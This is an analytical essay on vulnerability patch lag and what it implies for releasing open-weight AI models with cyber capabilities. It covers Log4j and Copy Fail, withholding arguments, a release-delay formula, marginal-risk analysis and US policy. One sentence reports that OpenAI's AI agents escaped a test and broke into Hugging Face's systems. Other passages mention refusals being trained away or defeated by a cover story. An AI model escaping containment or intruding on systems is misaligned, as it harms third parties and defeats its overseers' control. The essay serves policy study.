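# What vulnerability patch-lag data implies for releasing open model weights

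## What patch lag is, and what cannot be patched once model weights are public

Patch lag is the time between a fix for a software flaw becoming available and someone installing it on the machines that need it. Researchers have measured it for more than two decades, mainly because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, then attack machines that don't yet have the fix. These measurements are now also relevant to decisions about releasing AI models. Some models can find software flaws and write code to exploit them, and some developers publish such models with open weights, which means that anyone can download, run and modify them. Developers cannot recall a model once its weights are public, and the danger this poses depends partly on how quickly others patch the software that the model could help to attack.

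### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read private files or take over the machine. It may go unnoticed for years. A well-meaning researcher who finds one usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately and waiting a set time, often 90 days, before publishing details. The vendor writes a fix, ships it in a new version and publishes an advisory describing the flaw. Each person or company running the program is then responsible for installing the new version. An attacker can exploit the flaw at any stage. They may find it independently, hear of it through a leak, work it out from the fix, or wait for the advisory and target whoever has not updated.

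The Log4j flaw of 2021 passed through all these stages. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep logs, and programmers had built it into thousands of other packages. The dates below come from the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2013 | The project's volunteers accept a new feature that contains the flaw |
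| 24 November 2021 | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reports the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, and includes a working demonstration |
| 29–30 November | Apache's developers review proposed fixes in publicly readable code |
| 1 December | A technology company sees the earliest known use of the flaw |
| 5–6 December | Apache adds the fix to its code and tags a test release, without an advisory |
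| 9 December | A post on the Chinese network WeChat makes the flaw public, and reports of attacks appear on Twitter |
| 10 December | Apache releases the fixed version, 2.15.0 |
| 14–28 December | Researchers report further flaws, and Apache follows with three more versions |

Users had no fixed release to install until 10 December. For any attacker who knew of it before then, the flaw was a zero-day, meaning one that attackers know or use before a fix exists. From 10 December it was an n-day, meaning one that is publicly known and fixed but still present on every machine that nobody has updated. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) defines the patch gap as the window between a fix being published and reaching users, which here was the eleven days from 29 November to 10 December. Patch lag began on 10 December, and its length differs from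 machine to machine. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

Time to exploit is the number of days from a reference date to the first observed attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. The figure depends on which reference date is used and what counts as an attack. In the case of Log4j, the company that saw activity on 1 December judged it consistent with someone testing the Alibaba engineer's own demonstration. The Board, which also examined classified material, found no other sign of use before 9 December. Without the 1 December activity, time to exploit is zero days from disclosure or minus one from the fixed release; with it, the figures are minus eight and minus nine. Anyone who averages time to exploit over hundreds of flaws has to make these choices for each one.

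The patch gap may also have led to the flaw becoming public. The security firm behind the WeChat post had analysed Apache's test release. The Board thought it was a reasonable hypothesis that the firm, or someone connected with it, had discovered the flaw there, but could not verify this. Apache had already decided that keeping the details private was impractical for such a widely used component.

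One company recorded a spike in scanning less than two hours after publication, and five days after disclosure the network firm Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploitation attempts a second. Defenders were slow because no list existed of the products that contained Log4j, so many organisations first had to find out whether they had it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response. But an unpatched machine is not necessarily attacked, and the Board found that exploitation had run lower than many experts predicted, with the caveat that no authoritative source tracks it.

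A flaw disclosed in 2026 had a longer patch gap. "Copy Fail" let any ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it, and had been in the kernel, the core of the operating system, since 2017, according to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape*. The security firm Xint (2026) found the flaw in about an hour with its scanning tool and reported it on 23 March. The fix entered the public kernel code on 1 April, four weeks before the flaw was disclosed on 29 April. Within days of disclosure, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its KEV catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to The Stack's *Copy Fail exploitation has begun, and Brian Pak is sorry*.

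During those four weeks anyone could read the fix, but the kernel's security team had not warned the distributors who package Linux for users, which was normal practice. The kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) explained in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* that the team's role ends when a fix lands in the main code and that it makes no announcements to anyone. Distributors had to work out for themselves that this change mattered more than the others.

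Attackers may watch public code more closely than distributors do. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes repairing a library that handles web traffic for programs written in the OCaml language. Developers would usually fix such a flaw privately, then tell affected users, then publish an advisory. Madhavapeddy instead published the proposed fix before release so that more people could check it, and within about ten minutes a server running the library received probes that matched the flaw. Madhavapeddy took the timing as a sign that automated watchers follow public code repositories. One server's log is weak evidence, though, because scanners constantly try similar strings against web servers.

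### What a developer can change after launch

A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, describes a range of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, to models that people reach through an app or a programming interface, to models whose weights anyone can download. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private, so "open-weight" does not mean "open source" in the usual sense.

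A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls, or that a partner operates on its behalf. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, ban accounts and, as a last resort, switch the model off. If someone finds a wording that gets round the model's refusals, the developer can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, and every user gets the change at the same time. A closed model has a patch lag close to zero because there is, in effect, one installation, and the developer maintains it.

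Closed models are also vulnerable. The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. The advantage of keeping a model closed is that its developer can respond after an attack.

Publishing the weights ends that chance. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the same measures and concludes that a developer loses them permanently at release. People can run copies on private machines that nobody monitors, and they can often train the refusals away. Bengio and colleagues write, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." A developer can publish an improved version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

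AISI also counts this permanence among the benefits. Users can build on open weights knowing that no provider can alter or retire them, and can keep their data on their own machines. A hospital that has tested one version of a model may want a guarantee that the version will stay available and unchanged, even though the same permanence worries a security agency.

Some weaker controls remain once weights are public. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though not to motivated ones. Licences can also set conditions. The licence for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, required a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that wanted to offer the model as a service, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Such a condition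 may influence a large cloud company, but it does nothing to stop a criminal who has downloaded a copy. The most useful control comes before publication, and Z.ai added two weeks of safety assessment before releasing the weights because of the model's cybersecurity abilities.

### Two withdrawals that did not work

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that the company Runway created with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that a major data set used to train it and similar models included hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing model weights, still hosted the model, which had been downloaded there more than six million times in a month. The model's page disappeared shortly after Hugging Face was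 asked, for the article, why it was still hosting the model. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down and referred the question to Runway, which did not reply.

The model was still available on Civitai, another hosting site, along with hundreds of models derived from it. A community account on Hugging Face also put up a copy, and in November 2025 Hugging Face listed 2.36 million monthly downloads for it. The copy was easy to find. When the forum user aki0327 asked for help with the dead page in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, someone replied with the address of a repository holding the same content. Monthly downloads had fallen by more than half since the withdrawal, but newer image generators could account for much of the drop. The concern about misuse was also real. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues described modified open-weight image generators as the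 most common tools for making AI-generated abuse imagery.

Withdrawing a model within hours of its release can still be too late. Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to public sites. Nothing indicates that the model would have failed the test, so the case is evidence about recall but provides little evidence about harm.

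### The model and the software it can attack

After a release, then, two different things may need repair, and patch-lag data suit one of them much better than the other.

The first is the software that the model can help people attack, such as a browser, an operating system or a component like Log4j. Its maintainers can still write and release fixes, but the fixes arrive late, and patch-lag data measures the delay. Suppose an attacker needs T days to turn a published fix into a working attack, and a given machine takes L days to install the fix. If L is larger than T, the machine is open to that attack for L − T days. If L is 30 and T is 20, the exposure is 10 days, and a model that cuts T to 2 raises it to 28. Cutting T again, from two days to two hours, adds less than two days, so once T is small, the exposure depends almost entirely on L. This calculation leaves out how many people can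 build the attack, and a freely available model may change that number more than it changes T.

The second is the released model, which might turn out to have a dangerous ability or refusals that are easy to remove. Patch-lag data offer only an analogy here, because the people the developer most needs to reach have a reason not to update. The owner of an out-of-date server is the likely victim of an attack and benefits from updating, even slowly, but someone who wants to misuse a model benefits from keeping the old copy. The analogy works better for honest users. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies that build open weights into their products inherit the model's flaws. These companies may put off changing models for the same reasons they put off updating servers.

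Madhavapeddy's account of the OCaml library involves both kinds of repair. Before publishing the fix, Madhavapeddy asked Claude Fable, a closed model from Anthropic, to search for related flaws. It refused because Madhavapeddy was not in Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gives selected defenders early access. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, did the search and found several related problems. Anthropic can loosen or tighten its restriction for every user at any time. DeepSeek cannot do this for copies that people have already downloaded, and in this case the person who benefited was a maintainer trying to protect users.

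### Models that recur in the evidence

- **Claude Mythos Preview**, April 2026. A closed Anthropic model with restricted access. AISI named it, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as showing some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.
- **GLM-5.2**, June 2026. An open-weight model from Z.ai, and the most cyber-capable one that AISI had found at the time of its tests.
- **GLM-5.3**, weights published on 28 August 2026. Z.ai's successor model, which Ament and colleagues used in their experiments on browser patch gaps.
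- **Kimi K3.1 Pro**, weights published in early November 2026. An open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Shortly before the weights came out, Ament and colleagues wrote that early benchmark results suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

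## The case for testing first and withholding dangerous weights

A developer cannot take back published weights, so the best chance of preventing harm from them comes before publication. Some researchers conclude that developers should keep the weights of certain highly capable models private, at least for a time. People often confuse this position with a second one, which would let developers publish any model that passes a mandatory safety test and let a government block any model that fails.

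### Withholding weights and testing them

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should by default withhold a highly capable model's weights if they find that its threat outweighs the benefits of publishing it. Developers could offer access some other way, for instance through a service they control. The paper accepted that open-sourcing had brought large net benefits for most software and AI. It did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish, but its authors expected models soon that might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought some models would be too risky to publish "at least initially", though better defences might later make them safe to release.

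They also wanted risk assessments to cover what other people could turn a model into. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further on data they choose, so testers need to do the same before release. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking exercises, then compared the results with other open and closed models. OpenAI published the weights, so testing first doesn't have to lead to withholding them.

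Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants legally binding tests for advanced AI models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares these models to aircraft, which a regulator must certify before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. OpenAI had made a weaker proposal eight days earlier. Its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

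In late July, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Amodei rejected the idea in a statement published by Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and noted that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. He wanted open and closed models to face the same mandatory tests, and thought the results should settle whether open models carry more risk. By September his position had become more demanding, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities.

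Open-weight releases are much harder to reverse than closed ones. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the June essay lists three remedies: fines, a stop on the developer's further releases, and, in extreme cases, limits on access to models already in use. An agency can impose the last of these on a closed model. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). No company could carry out such an order for weights already downloaded. Under the framework, independent evaluators would also review a developer's latest risk report, which may be up to six months old. For open weights that could be too late, and testing would have to be finished before publication, as Amodei proposed in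 his July statement.

### Why an error would last

A developer can publish withheld weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. This gives the developer some reason to wait if it is unsure how dangerous the model is and expects to learn more soon.

The value of testing first and withholding dangerous weights depends on how long a mistaken release would go on doing harm. The Log4j case showed that not everyone fixes their software within days, so a model that was good at attacking known flaws would not soon run out of targets. Seger and colleagues cite evidence that developers and users who build on open-source software fail to install patches more often than not, even where the licence requires it. They expected model updates to spread even less well, because a safety update usually removes something the model could do. Even an honest user, such as an artist who makes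 nudes with an image generator, may have a reason to keep the old version.

A mistaken release mostly harms people who had no part in the decision. The developer gains users and reputation, and the users gain a free model, but the owner of an unpatched server may gain nothing. For this kind of reason, Seger and colleagues thought that private laboratories should share control over release decisions.

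Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, raised this worry on 17 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI's own AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *The Defender’s Window*, he wrote that OpenAI had been giving its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but that other companies had since released open-weight models a few months behind the leading ones. He wrote that the next, due at the end of August, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that his post linked to Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

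Brockman's warning was a forecast, and he did not call for blocking the release. He urged companies to use AI to find and fix their own flaws while they still had an advantage. There was also some evidence against alarm. In July, US and UK government testers tried Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on 41 tasks that involved attacking software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. That result is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, against 32.2% for Kimi K3.

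Delaying release can also cause irreversible harm. If a maintainer would have used the model to find a flaw in March, and an attacker finds it in April, publishing the weights in May does not help the victims. Withholding the weights from the public does not guarantee that they stay private, either. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta shared LLaMA only with approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights within about a week.

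### When waiting pays

To weigh the harm of delay against the harm that testing can prevent, suppose that waiting for a test causes users and defenders a total loss of b. With probability p, the test reveals a danger that would cause a loss L if the weights were public. The developer then keeps the weights private, but with probability q another developer releases equally capable weights and the loss L happens anyway.

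Releasing at once has an expected loss of pL. Testing first costs b for certain, plus qpL for the cases in which someone else releases the dangerous capability. Testing first is therefore better when b + qpL is smaller than pL, which rearranges to:

**(1 − q)pL > b**

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, releasing it would cause a loss of 1,000 if it is, and waiting would cause a loss of 10. If nobody else would release an equivalent model, waiting avoids an expected loss of 20, so it is worthwhile. If the chance that someone else will release one, q, is 60%, waiting avoids an expected loss of only 8 and is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is q = 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small chance of a large loss can justify a delay, and that a rival's release can remove the justification without making the model any safer.

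The developer may publish even when q is zero and society would be better off if it waited. If it bears the whole cost of waiting but only a tenth of any loss, it compares an expected loss of 2 with a waiting cost of 10, and publishes. This is the main argument for making the test compulsory.

The formula relies on several assumptions:

- The test always detects the danger and never raises a false alarm.
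- The developer withholds the model if the test finds a danger, and nobody steals or leaks the weights.
- L is the net loss, after subtracting whatever good the dangerous model would have done.
- A rival's release causes the whole loss, however much later it comes.
- The decision-maker cares only about averages. Someone who wanted extra protection against catastrophe would wait more often.

The assumption about rivals is particularly crude. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites AISI's estimate from July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber capabilities. So q for today's best closed model may be close to 0 over the next month but close to 1 over a few years. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that because the gap is narrowing, nobody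 can now restrict these capabilities to well-meaning users. OpenAI, in its cybersecurity action plan, also expects them to spread worldwide, but sees a temporary lead as time to build defences. On that view, a delay can be worthwhile even if a rival's release is certain, provided that defenders use the time.

The case for withholding also depends on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) replaces the single probability q with separate rates at which skilled attackers and ordinary defenders find a substitute for a withheld model. In its illustrative baseline, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders about 1.43. After a year of withholding, an expected 61% of skilled attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Immediate release would therefore have raised access at that point by 39 percentage points for skilled attackers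 and 50 for defenders. It would have raised access by nearly 100 points for opportunistic attackers, who have little ability to find a substitute.

This makes withholding look best against people with few other options and worst against a state that can steal a model or build its own. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model permanently under the developer's control was the best policy in 18% of them. That share was 2.5% in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% in the quarter with the most. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities and that they change a lot with the ranges chosen for the assumptions. I would put more weight on the increase with opportunistic misuse than on any of the percentages.

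### What a test can and cannot find

Real tests miss some dangerous models. If a test detects only half of them, it avoids half as much expected loss, and in the example waiting breaks even only when q is zero. False alarms also matter because most models are safe. Out of 1,000 models with the same 2% risk, 20 would be dangerous and 980 safe. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of the safe models would hold back 49.

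There is good reason to doubt that tests can show a model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what its own models could do in real attacks, even though it had full access to them.

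If a regulator may block a model only when a test proves it dangerous, some dangerous models will get through. But if developers must prove that a model is safe, perhaps no highly capable model will ever pass, and the testing requirement would amount to the ban that Amodei says he does not want. His proposal's only standard of proof is the phrase "unacceptable risks", so the outcome would depend largely on how an agency interpreted it.

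Zhang's suggestion is to make the tests easier to interpret by stating beforehand who the attacker is supposed to be. A model that gives a beginner no useful help in an afternoon might still save an experienced team weeks of work. Zhang describes a potential attacker by six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology or network security
- organisational capacity
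- operational infrastructure
- money
- the time available

Testers would write down a level for each attribute before they began, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial before seeing its results. They could then say whether a model helped an attacker of that kind, and other testers could compare their findings. Zhang thinks this is most urgent for open weights, because the developer has to anticipate every likely attacker before release and cannot respond to the ones it missed. The method makes it harder to present a result about beginners as if it covered everyone, though it does not make a test more sensitive.

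### The advocates' commercial interests

Anthropic sells closed models, and rules that slow the release of free competitors could help its business. In July it was the most prominent company not to sign an industry letter defending open weights. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

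Amodei acknowledged in the July statement that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. His tests would apply to Anthropic's own models. They would cover only developers that use very large amounts of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which leaves out start-ups and universities. The case for withholding also has supporters with much less to gain. Most of Seger's co-authors on the 2023 paper worked at universities and non-profit institutes.

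These replies answer the charge of bad faith better than the charge of unequal effect. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would judge the risk that remains after a developer's active safeguards. A closed model can pass with the help of monitoring and account bans, while an open-weight model with the same abilities has to pass without them. The rule would therefore be harder on open developers even if regulators applied it fairly. Supporters may be right that this reflects a real difference in risk, but a company that sells closed models should not set the threshold.

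### Developers in other countries

A national rule leaves foreign developers free to publish, and Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A rule that binds only American companies may therefore leave q in the formula so high that the rule does more harm than good.

US policy is unsettled even for American models. In early August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the government's voluntary review of new models exempted American open-weight ones. Later that month, Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reported that the White House planned to include open-weight models once their cyber capabilities matched those of Claude Mythos. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the US House of Representatives, defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification,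 which appears to cover published weights.

Amodei answers that testing would have to be global and include even the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China would also suffer from an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon. In the meantime, he would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which might slow the training of models that are not subject to American law. Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3 for safety checks suggests that a Chinese developer will sometimes delay a release briefly without being forced to.

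Even partial agreement could make a difference. In the example, lowering q from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the avoided loss from 8 to 12, which makes waiting worthwhile again. Without any agreement, the case for a national rule is strongest when a model is clearly ahead of every open-weight model available abroad, and it weakens as foreign developers catch up.

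## The case for open release and the marginal-risk argument

Most supporters of open release accept that nobody can recall published weights. They disagree with Amodei about how much one release adds to the existing danger, and about who suffers when a developer withholds a model. They think determined attackers will get capable models anyway, so withholding weights mostly harms defenders.

### The industry letter

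The best-known statement of this view is Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation, with OpenAI joining later. Anthropic replied with Amodei's July statement on open weights.

The signatories argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Defenders could use a closed model, but its developer would then decide who counts as a defender. Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer, turned to an open-weight model for this reason. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* similarly argues that without open models, these abilities would stay with a few well-resourced organisations.

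Attackers and defenders with equal access still get unequal results, though. An attacker needs only one machine that still has the flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write the fix and get everyone to install it. A model can greatly speed up finding and fixing the flaw, but installing the fix often depends on an administrator who has to schedule downtime.

The letter also relies on the open-source argument that more reviewers find more flaws. Open-source software has a mixed record on this. The Log4j flaw was in publicly readable code for eight years before anyone reported it. Cheap models could improve on that, since they can read far more code than volunteers have time for. The signatories apply the same argument to the models themselves, which outside researchers can test and strengthen. But a fix to an open model has less reach than a software fix, because someone who wants the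 unsafe version can keep it.

Their remaining security argument is about dependence on a few suppliers. Closed models, they write, "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and when there are only a few providers, each is a single point of failure. The US order of June 2026, for example, cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a security team abroad that had built its work around either model would have lost it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also calls the restrictions on Mythos excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. This is a good argument for having some strong open models available, but a weaker one for publishing any particular model on the day it is ready.

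The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is often reasonable for software that a vendor can update, but by the time an open-weight model has been shown to cause harm, it is too late to do anything about that model.

Many of the signatories stand to gain. Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. But the list also includes CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Mozilla and Red Hat, which have to protect customers or maintain widely used software.

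### Lambert's argument and its revision

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, published *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in the newsletter Interconnects in April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. He recalled that people had called open weights extremely dangerous in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and again in 2023, when it released GPT-4. Both alarms had passed, but he took the 2026 alarm more seriously because the world's software is plainly vulnerable.

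Even so, he doubted that publishing such a model would let everyone use it. An attacker would need the weights, the software that gives the model its tools, and the hardware to run it. He guessed that a model of about 8 trillion parameters would need roughly 100 high-end Nvidia processors, costing about $10,000 a day. That would stop a teenager but probably not a well-funded criminal group, and a smaller model with the same skills would cost less to run.

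Lambert conceded that cyberattacks might be a "red line" beyond which releasing weights becomes morally grey. He said he did not know how much defenders could fix during months of private access to Mythos, or what would never get fixed. Either way, he thought a general ban would be a mistake, because a country that stopped building open models would lose its influence over them while another country kept building them.

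By early October, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and Lambert thought the model had reached Mythos's level. Seeing little public sign of harm, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a jump to something new.

A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, including one in PHP, the language behind much of the web. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) conceded that he should have said what "fine" meant and was no longer sure it was the right word. He gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability, and expected the software industry to be forced into expensive changes in how it works. He still largely stood by his earlier claim, but was "nervous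 about it" and noted that he was not a security expert. He also still believed that open models help balance attack and defence.

October's events don't clearly support either side. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that researchers found the PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and that the planned secrecy around the fix ended more than six hours early. The episode is therefore better evidence of how fast AI now finds flaws than of the effects of open weights. Once the fix was public, though, anyone with a capable open model could study it.

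Lambert's early-October evidence also had a gap. No provider keeps a record when someone runs a model on their own hardware, so attackers could have used GLM-5.3 a good deal without any attacks being attributed to it. The lack of evidence counts for more against the worst predictions, because people would have noticed if attackers had crippled a country's infrastructure, whichever model was responsible.

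### How to assess marginal risk

Lambert asked what changes when a model becomes open, given everything attackers already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that question into a procedure for assessing marginal risk, which they define as the extra risk that open models bring compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. They reviewed seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had analyzed marginal risk incompletely. Those six may still be correct, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk.

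The procedure has six steps. Here is each one applied to a model that turns published fixes into attacks.

1. Identify the threat, including who carries it out and with what resources. Suppose a criminal group of moderate skill watches public code for security fixes. It gives each fix to a model, asks for a working attack, and uses the result on machines that have not updated. A state agency would need a separate analysis, because its own staff can already do this.

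2. Estimate the risk without open models. People have worked backwards from fixes by hand for decades, and free tools such as Metasploit already help them attack known flaws. What matters is how many groups can do it, for what share of fixes, and how quickly.

3. List the existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues mention layered security, in which a second barrier stops an attacker who gets through the first, and bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. Layers still help after a fix is public. Bounties don't, because someone has already found the flaw. The main defence is installing the fix, so patch lag belongs in this step.

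4. Look for evidence of added risk. Lambert quotes an experiment in which Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visiting Firefox user's computer. That establishes ability. Marginal risk also depends on whether criminals use the ability, and on what they would have managed without it.

5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt. Vendors can shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, and can make updates automatic. Kapoor and colleagues expected AI to favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems and can search them for signs of attack. That advantage is real for a company with a security team, but much smaller for a clinic with an old server and no one to look after it.

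6. State the assumptions. Theirs were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and would not see the balance between attack and defence shift dramatically as models improved. For published fixes one should add an assumption about patch lag, since a faster attack does little against a machine that updates within the hour.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed a related threat, the automated discovery of unknown flaws, and judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had done this with open models. But they found that open models already posed considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent, and that good defences looked hard to build. Marginal-risk analysis can therefore count against openness. Their low estimate for cyberattacks dates from early 2024, and it does not carry over to published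 fixes, because anyone can use a fix to locate the flaw.

The paper also acknowledges that its procedure does not weigh risks against benefits, consider the downsides of not releasing a model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A low marginal risk is therefore only one factor in deciding whether to release a model.

### Marginal risk in US policy

The US government adopted the idea in the same year, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, produced the report after President Biden ordered a study of open weights in October 2023. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology or lesser AI models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation.

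NTIA found too little evidence under that test either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It called the added cybersecurity risk unclear and recommended that the government monitor models, track how far open ones trailed closed ones, and keep the power to act. It also acknowledged that its approach might produce evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model only after the model's release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public.

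The release of GLM-5.3 supports this point. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of the model on 17 September, when the weights had already been public for 20 days. CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Since 2024, federal policy has moved towards openness, with some hesitation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan stressed the importance of open-weight models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, but on 2 June 2026 it instead issued *Executive Order 14409*, which set up a voluntary review before release. The order also directed agencies to create a clearinghouse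 for finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If it works, the clearinghouse could shorten patch lag regardless of what happens to open models.

That review exempted American open-weight models, at least at first. It covered closed American models only if they had state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026).

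The exemption seems backwards, since the government would examine the models that a developer can still withdraw and skip those it can't. Marginal risk is a possible defence, because if American open models trail Chinese ones that are already public, each new American release adds little risk. It is hard to know whether officials reasoned this way, because the framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Lobbying also continues, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

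### The choice of baseline

Kapoor and colleagues left open which comparison to make. Their definition allows several, and the answer can change completely from one to the next.

Suppose that after a new open-weight release, 1,200 criminal groups can turn a published fix into a working attack within two days. These numbers are invented.

| The world used for comparison | Groups able to do it | Groups the release adds |
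|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 1,100 |
| Closed models only, with refusals that usually hold | 200 | 1,000 |
| Closed models only, with refusals that a cover story defeats | 900 | 300 |
| Closed models and the open models already public | 1,000 | 200 |

One analyst could truthfully report a twelvefold increase and another a 20 percent increase. Under NTIA's three conditions, a risk must exceed every comparison, so only the last 200 groups would count.

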